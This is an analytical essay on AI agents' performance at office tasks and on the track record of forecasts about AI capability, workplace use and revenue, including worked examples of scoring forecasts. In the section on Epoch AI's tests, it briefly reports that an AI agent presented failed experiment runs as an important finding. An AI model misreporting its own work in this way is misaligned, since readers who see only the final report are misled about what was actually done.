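A company can use an agent every day and still redo most of the agent's work. Hong reports that no model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's latest round of tests on its own staff's tasks, published on November 17, 2026. The models tested included the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In the October round that Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

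Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements it would expect an employee to meet, and would consider handing over a task only if the agent met all of them. The leading models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean they did 65% of the work. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take up most of a person's time.

The remaining 35% can include serious errors. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 made a more obvious mistake when it designed a graphic so crowded that it was hard to read, despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

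The test is small and strict. The models had one attempt, whereas a new employee could ask a question halfway through or revise a draft after comments. Failing every task is also less informative than it sounds, because there were so few. On the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects, the best agent in July produced acceptable work 15.8% of the time. An agent with that success rate would fail all of 11 independent tasks about 15% of the time.

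Epoch also removes tasks from the test once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The results cover only work that agents haven't mastered yet, so agents could take over a growing share of Epoch's work and still fail every task in the test.

Still, the results make it harder to blame disappointing AI projects on companies alone. Young considers it settled that such projects fail for organisational reasons, not because of the models' abilities. But Epoch's staff know a great deal about AI and had every reason to make the test work, and they would still have rejected or revised the output of every task in the October round.

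Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had tried to automate his own job in February. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could turn data into an article that Epoch would want to publish, even with two rounds of comments from staff, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, had handled the footnotes badly when copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, which sounds like a much easier task. Ho gave a 10% chance that an AI could do this by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

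### Jobs

If agents seldom finish office work to an employee's standard, we would expect them to have replaced few office workers so far. McKinsey's surveys are consistent with this. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's total employment over the following year. In 2026, only about half that share reported that it had done so. Even so, the share expecting a decline over the coming year rose to 39%.

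These are respondents' opinions about why employment changed. A manager who cuts staff because sales are weak may prefer to blame AI, while one who leaves posts empty because of AI may not count that as a decline in employment. The sample may also have changed between the two surveys.

Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference by video in May 2026 that he had also expected more entry-level office jobs to be gone by then, and that "my intuitions were just off", according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*. He thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology itself. Cotra said something similar in 2023 about her own forecasts.

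Altman changed his mind partly because of an experiment in which AI answered his emails and Slack messages under the name "Sam's AI". He gave it up almost immediately, mainly because he didn't want to hand over his dealings with other people. The AI was in effect a simple version of the digital twin that Zoom's Eric Yuan expected would do 90% of a person's work.

His experience is weak evidence about people whose work involves fewer relationships, such as clerks who copy figures from invoices. The company he runs also benefits if people worry less about losing jobs to AI. But his admission went against his earlier expectations, and it fits the surveys better than those expectations did.

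### The colleague on the call

None of these adoption figures measures how many people share a screen with an agent and talk to it as they would to a colleague. They also don't separate agents that take notes in meetings from agents that do the work people discuss there. Someone who asks Copilot to summarise a single meeting over four weeks could count as an active user, just like someone who uses it all day.

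Note-taking is much easier. A note-taker needs a transcript and a language model to summarise it. It doesn't have to follow the screen, decide when to speak or have permission to change anything, and it can take several minutes to finish. If it records a decision incorrectly, the people in the meeting can correct it. An assistant can therefore attend every meeting in a company without doing any of the work that Gates or Yuan had in mind.

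Companies now sell agents for the rest of the job. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and troubleshoot problems on the user's screen. In OpenAI's simulations of long computer-use tasks, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

At that speed, agents are better suited to work that people hand over after a call than to helping during one. A person who has explained the problem with a spreadsheet can leave the agent to fix it and check the result later. Fixing one formula should take far less than 40 minutes, but on a live call even a two-minute wait gives the person time to find the missing row themselves.

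## What the errors show about forecasting AI

Around the start of 2025, Cotra looked back on the debate Habryka had hosted and found that she had been wrong in both directions. Agents' test scores had risen almost twice as fast as she expected, but non-programmers had again got less use out of agents than she had expected.

She based her forecast of the test scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems released in January 2021. Language models took about a year and a half to get halfway to the top score and roughly another year to get close to it. She assumed that tests of agents would follow the same pattern, so she expected that by the end of 2024 agents would reliably do moderately difficult half-hour tasks and struggle with anything over an hour. But by then they were already completing some self-contained programming tasks that take experts several hours.

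### How one person can err in both directions

To predict when people will use an agent, a forecaster has to estimate how fast agents improve and how good an agent must be before anyone relies on it. If both estimates are too low, agents may reach the predicted test scores early, and people may still start using them later than predicted.

Suppose agents have a 50% time horizon of 4 minutes, meaning that they complete half of the tasks that take a person that long. A forecaster expects this horizon to double every eight months and thinks people will delegate half-hour errands once agents complete half of them. The horizon reaches 32 minutes after three doublings, so the forecaster expects delegation to begin in two years. The horizon actually doubles every four months and reaches 32 minutes in one year, but people want a 95% success rate. On METR's curve, with β equal to 1, that requires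 a horizon 19 times as long as the errand, which takes about 17 more months to reach. People therefore start delegating these errands after 29 months, five months later than forecast, even though the horizon reached 32 minutes a year earlier than forecast.

These figures are invented. The delay was longer for office workers. Most of the tests Cotra mentioned cover programming and other technical work, so high scores on them were weak evidence that an agent could book a trip or reschedule a meeting.

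Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about what the absence of AI assistants that shop and book meetings implied. Cotra argued that if they had arrived in 2024, this would have been some evidence that much more powerful AI was near, so their absence had to be some evidence that it wasn't. Kokotajlo hadn't expected such assistants until a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence hardly changed his mind.

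Both positions are consistent with probability theory. Someone might start with a 50% probability that powerful AI is near, and think assistants had a 60% chance of arriving by 2024 if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't. The absence of assistants would then lower the 50% to 36%. If the two chances were 35% and 30%, it would fall only to 48%. Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether a useful assistant has to come long before more powerful AI, and the late arrival of assistants in offices doesn't settle that.

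### Scores for written forecasts

Cotra relied partly on her memory of what she had expected. Forecasts recorded with a probability and a deadline are better evidence. One example is the short March 2023 list by the forecaster who wrote "all" when they meant "most". Seven of its predictions had come due by the end of that year.

| Prediction for the end of 2023 | Probability | Correct? | Squared error |
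|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT can generate images | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft announce no video features for a finished language model | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| All public models that accept sound transcribe it first | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| All public models that accept images process them directly | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Some public model uses a simple tool, such as web search | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
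| ChatGPT uses such a tool | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| No public product is meant to spend its users' money | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.1575, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Almost three quarters of the total error comes from the audio forecast, which was wrong because Google's Gemini processed sound directly. If that forecast had said "most" instead of "all", the score would have been about 0.04.

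When scoring the video prediction, the forecaster didn't count Gemini as a finished model that accepts video, because Google's demonstration had relied on still images. If a stricter judge had counted Gemini, the score would have risen to 0.27, worse than answering 50% every time.

The stated probabilities add up to 5.75 correct predictions out of seven, and six were correct. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated those probabilities would expect to score about 0.135. These results don't support the author's conclusion that, apart from the audio miss, the list was too cautious because everything else came true. Seven predictions are too few to prove good calibration, but these give no reason to be bolder. They also cover only features and products over nine months, so they don't show how well use can be forecast.

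Cotra began recording numerical forecasts in December 2024, in a survey about the following year. Her scorecard on Planned Obsolescence shows that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, the opposite of the errors she remembered making. The main exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered the survey.

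She had also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together would be earning at a rate of about $17 billion a year by December 2025. The actual rate was about $30.5 billion, so her forecast was 44% too low. Part of the error may come from the survey, which gave a figure of $4.5 billion for the end of 2024. A friend of hers found that $6.4 billion was closer. She had multiplied the survey's figure by the growth she expected. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, which is 21% too low.

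Cotra pointed out that this was the opposite of the conventional view, which is that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. She felt she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years but had no clear written predictions to check.

Other forecasters made similar errors about 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, cite a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* came close on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. Using data up to July 2026, the scenario's forecasters raised their estimate of the actual pace of progress from 65% to about 75% of the predicted pace.

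### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra based her January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year mainly on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. In her later post on Planned Obsolescence, she calculated what other trends would have given. The average pace from 2019 to 2025 implied about 16 hours, the pace since 2024 implied 43, and the pace in 2025 alone implied 54. By November, the best models could finish tasks about a working week long, so the forecasts from the faster trends were closer. Even when a trend is clear, a forecaster has to choose which years to extrapolate, and here that choice changed the forecast by a factor of more than three.

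She also chose ten tasks that AI might do by the end of the year, giving five about an 80% chance and five about a 20% chance. She scored them early, in August, with help from two AI models, and Planned Obsolescence (2026) published the results. AI had solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which she had rated likely. It had also produced new mathematics good enough for a top journal, which she had rated unlikely, though people doubted that an agent could write the paper well enough by itself. Claude had finished two Pokémon games.

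Cotra had also thought it likely that an agent could organise a birthday party for about twenty children. The agent would have to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order food and decorations within a budget. Each step seemed possible, but Cotra could find no clear case of an agent doing them all, so she marked the prediction as unclear. She had thought it unlikely that an agent could organise a wedding for a hundred guests, and agents were still far from able to do so. She blamed their poor reliability and judgement.

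Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But organising the party is much more like office work than the Olympiad is. It involves waiting for replies, dealing with people who change their minds, and spending someone else's money. If the year ends without an agent organising one, that forecast will add 0.64 to her total squared error, the same amount as the mathematics paper will if she counts it as achieved. Her average score would then not show that she was too optimistic about logistics and too pessimistic about mathematics.

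### The direction of the errors

| Type | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Cotra, 2023: agents near top scores in two to three years | On course for 1 to 1.5 years | Too slow |
| Benchmarks | Cotra, 2024: scores at the end of 2025 | Lower on nearly every test | Too fast |
| Benchmarks | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Benchmarks | Cotra, 2026: a 24-hour horizon by December | About a working week by November | Too slow |
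| Products | Adept, 2022: customers within a year | Opened experimental tools after 18 months | Too fast |
| Products | March 2023 list: no model processes sound directly that year | Gemini did | Too slow |
| Use | Cotra, 2023: an agent she would let book her travel, before hour-long programming tasks | Programming came first | Too fast |
| Use | American businesses, winter 2025–26: 22% using AI within six months | 19.8% in early May | Slightly too fast |
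| Revenue | Cotra, 2024: $17 billion a year for three companies | $30.5 billion | Too low |
| Revenue | *AI 2027*: $18 billion a year for OpenAI | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |

The rows are not a random sample, but their benchmark and product errors went both ways. Only the errors about use and revenue were consistent, with use missed in one direction and revenue in the other. The rows therefore don't fit a simple pattern of forecasters underestimating test results and overestimating everything else.

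Revenue can grow faster than use because a few customers can pay a great deal. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up computing bills of $23,000 a day with coding agents. A customer who paid that much on 250 working days a year would bring in about the same annual revenue as 24,000 people with $20-a-month subscriptions. Revenue is therefore good evidence that some customers find agents valuable but weak evidence of widespread use. A forecaster who concluded from the $30.5 billion figure that agents had reached ordinary offices would have repeated the mistake of 2023 despite having better data.

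### Doubling the wait or adding three years

If forecasts of AI use tend to be too early, forecasters should move them later. Erdil and Kokotajlo argued in 2023 about how much later. They started from Hofstadter's law, the writer Douglas Hofstadter's joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law.

Erdil said he would multiply the expected time, whatever the subject. Kokotajlo thought the right correction for AGI was more like adding three years. Erdil didn't name a multiplier, but if it were two, a ten-year AGI forecast would become twenty years by his method and about thirteen by Kokotajlo's.

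| Original forecast | Doubled | Three years added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 20 years | 13 years |

Kokotajlo's rule of adding three years sounds milder than doubling the wait, but it delays a forecast more when the event is less than three years away, as in most of the forecasts about office agents. He didn't apply the rule at that range. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait and said 2027. Adding three years would have given 2028.

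He didn't double longer forecasts, because they rested on trends. He argued that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, so it applies only to forecasts based on imagined steps. Extending a graph of the falling cost of computer chips doesn't involve imagining any steps, and nobody halves the graph's slope because projects tend to run late.

The right way to correct a forecast depends on what the forecaster got wrong. Suppose a company plans to introduce an agent in three steps of four months each. If every step takes twice as long as planned, the project takes two years, and doubling the forecast would have been the right correction. If the steps take four months each but the company forgot a one-year security review, the project also takes two years, but the right correction would have been to add a year. In a ten-year plan, slow steps would add ten years and the forgotten review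 would add one. Forecasts of office agents had both problems, because agents took longer to become reliable than people expected and many forecasts left out permissions and checking.

For the few forecasts with a known delay, doubling the predicted time works better than adding three years. The October 2023 list predicted that agents would handle forms and Excel by the end of 2024, about fourteen months away, and its author judged that they did so less than a year late. Doubling would have overshot slightly, while adding three years would have overshot by about two years. Adept hoped for customers within a year and opened its tools after a year and a half. However, the delay is known only for forecasts that have come true. Leaving out those that have not, such as a browser agent that people can trust with any program in an office, makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

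Kokotajlo's exemption for trends also holds up for capability forecasts. Cotra's 24-hour forecast relied mostly on a trend and already underestimated the pace of progress, so doubling the predicted wait would have made it less accurate.

### Whether deployment is a trend or a plan

In 2023, forecasters had no series of figures on how many people used agents at work to extrapolate from, because hardly anyone did. They had to imagine that a model would learn to operate office software, that a company would sell it, that an employer would approve it and that staff would hand over their work. The existing trends, in computing power and test scores, covered only the beginning of that sequence.

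By 2026, forecasters had some figures to extrapolate. The share of technology professionals who used agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year. A straight line would put it at 87% a year later and at an impossible 115% the year after that. Forecasters usually avoid this problem by extrapolating the odds, which rose about 3.2-fold, from 0.45 to 1.44. Another 3.2-fold rise in the odds would bring the share to about 82%.

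That trend rests on only two data points from a survey of people who chose to answer it, and it describes programmers, who were already the keenest users. Among all American businesses, use of any kind of AI rose by only about three percentage points between December and May. A forecaster who applied the programmers' growth rate to an insurance office would have to imagine the insurer overcoming obstacles that programmers never faced, so the forecast would again rest on a plan rather than an observed trend.

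### Other explanations for the optimism

Imagining steps can make a forecast too confident as well as too early. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening on time, the chance that all five do is only 33%. The usual remedy is to check how often similar cases succeeded, but this depends on choosing cases that are similar enough. Cotra used MATH as the comparison and got the speed of progress on the agent tests wrong by a factor of two. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* was an imagined sequence from beginning to end, but it was one of the better forecasts about assistants because it included two years in which most of them didn't work.

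Many forecasters also generalised from programmers' experience with agents. They worked at AI companies or had friends who did, and by 2025 those people were finding agents useful every day. This explains much of the optimism about 2025, but it can't explain forecasts made in 2022 and 2023, when agents were failing at programming too.

Commercial incentives probably did more to determine which forecasts became famous than to make the forecasts too optimistic. Altman, Weil, Yuan and Luan all had something to sell, and Cotra has said that some AI company employees have a record of predicting AGI too early, as one might expect from their incentives and the people around them. But Cotra, who worked for a grant-maker and had nothing to sell, also overestimated how much AI would be used.

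Companies sometimes make forecasts with dates, and these can come true. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met a goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal and measured the result itself. The condition of human direction also matters, because a month later its agents were finishing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Still, the forecast had both a deadline and a rough definition, unlike Altman's forecast about the workforce.

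Vague wording makes a forecaster's optimism harder to correct, even though it doesn't cause it. A forecaster who says that agents "may join the workforce" can later cite programmers' use of agents as confirmation and learn nothing about office work. Readers also tend to remember the strongest version of a forecast, as NDTV did when it replaced "may" with "will".

Memory also distorts the record, because people quote bold predictions, whether they failed or succeeded, more than cautious ones. *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 story that he "got it all right", but immediately lists exceptions. Few people quote the forecaster who said in March 2023 that no product would be spending its users' money by December. The error about use is real, because it also appears in records that forecasters graded in full themselves, but it was probably smaller than the famous quotations suggest.

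### How far to discount new forecasts

Anyone who says in late 2026 that agents will soon do most office work will hear that people said the same in 2023. Within limits, that is a fair reply to a forecast about the use of agents.

Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten predictions about office use an 80% chance, and three came true. The forecaster's next 80% should be lowered, but not all the way to 30%, because ten cases are too few to establish the true rate. One compromise is to treat the stated probability as equivalent to ten more cases, eight of them successes, which gives (8 + 3) / (10 + 10), or 55%. If the seven failures had one cause, such as unreliable agents, they should count for less than seven independent failures, and the reduction should shrink further once that cause is gone.

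The discount shouldn't apply to forecasts of capability, which have recently been too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Past misses also don't show that an event is far off, because someone who predicts it every year will be wrong until the year it happens.

Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures and deciding in advance which events should prompt a change of plan. Their examples of such events include AI systems completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. An office manager could likewise decide to review the company's rules on agents once an agent has completed 200 expense claims in a row without a mistake.

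### The forecasts of November 2026

This question became more urgent on November 10, 2026, when the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters in it expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

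The same group had been moving its dates in both directions. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was 2029, later than in *AI 2027*. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than he had thought (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. These reversals are a good sign, because forecasters who only ever postpone a prediction are probably not learning much from their misses, but the size of the April change is less reassuring.

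Its main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which matches 2^0.8. Even under their most aggressive forecasting model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

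Users should trust a model less after an event to which it gave such a low probability. If a rival model gave the same event a 40% chance, the odds should shift at least tenfold in the rival's favour, which is the best argument for a sharp revision. Lifland and colleagues also tried several other methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic.

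The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If the true figure were 1.4 and AI still accounted for 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress about 1.3-fold, not 1.7-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much it would support.

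Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR but changed his mind within weeks (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). He suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. Under one model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, without any help from better AI.

Tadepalli also distrusts what staff say about their own speed. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported working up to twelve times faster with AI. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, the company should prefer firing 98% of them to giving up its best models. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, the median answer was 40%, which he converts into a speed-up of about 1.3. But OpenAI asked about going back to an older model, not about working without AI, so the answer leaves out the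 older model's contribution. Still, METR's first trial, in which programmers misjudged their own speed, is a good reason to share his distrust.

Results from real work also count against the shorter timelines. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. An AI researcher needs both skills. Naam estimates that the tasks agents could complete at 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google were more than a hundred times shorter than the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, though, and outsiders can't rule that out because so much of its data is redacted.

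In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the dates moved in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He also thinks many people were reacting to evidence that had been available for months. If he is right, part of November's jump corrected forecasts that had been too slow.

The earlier errors are a reason to treat the two November forecasts differently. One is about AI research, which consists largely of code and experiments with measurable results, and the companies that build the agents also use them. Forecasts about that kind of work have recently been too slow about as often as too fast, so there is little reason to discount them for optimism. The other forecast, about all white-collar work, also depends on the assumption that an AI able to improve AI will soon be good at jobs with few measurable results.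 Tadepalli notes that METR's report contains no evidence for this, and Cotra's birthday party is a small reason to doubt it. Even if such an AI did arrive before 2028, "able to automate" describes what it could do, not when offices would use it. Forecasts of workplace use have been the most consistently too early.

### How to write a forecast of use

A forecast of deployment should be precise enough that a stranger could settle it. The errors above suggest a few rules:

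- Say who will do what and how often. Describe the behaviour instead of using the word "agent".
- Start from the latest measured figure for the same group of people. If nobody has measured it, say so, and treat the forecast as a plan that is likely to run late.
- Name the evidence that will settle the question, and decide what happens if it never appears.
- Give a probability for each of several dates, so that the scores distinguish a late event from one that never comes.
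- Forecast capability separately, with its own test.

The forecast about the colleague on the video call usually sounded something like this: "Soon people will share their screen with an AI and talk to it instead of asking a colleague." A version that could be scored might read:

> By December 31, 2028, at least 10% of office workers in the United States will, at least once a week, share their live screen with an AI system, talk to it about what is on the screen, and have it change something in the document or program during the conversation.

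The forecast would be scored against the first nationally representative survey to ask at least 2,000 office workers about all three actions in the last three months of 2028. If the true share were exactly 10%, a survey of that size could easily miss it by more than a percentage point, so the forecaster should agree beforehand to accept the published figure. If no such survey is published by the middle of 2029, the forecast is void. No regular survey asks this question yet, so someone who wants an answer may have to pay for a new survey.

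The same sentence can be used with several dates, so that an optimist who is wrong only about timing is penalized less than one who is wrong altogether. Suppose an optimist gives a 60% chance that the share will reach 10% by the end of 2027, 80% by the end of 2028 and 95% by the end of 2030. If the share first reaches 10% in 2029, the optimist's average score is 0.33. If it still hasn't reached 10% by the end of 2030, the average is a worse 0.63.

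A separate forecast could be that, by the same date, an AI system that anyone can buy will fix at least 95 of 100 spreadsheet problems it hasn't encountered before, in live spoken sessions, in no more time than an experienced colleague needs. If a system passes that test and the survey still finds that only 2% of office workers use one, the forecaster should look for the mistake in the assumptions about offices. If none does, that is enough to explain the low use.
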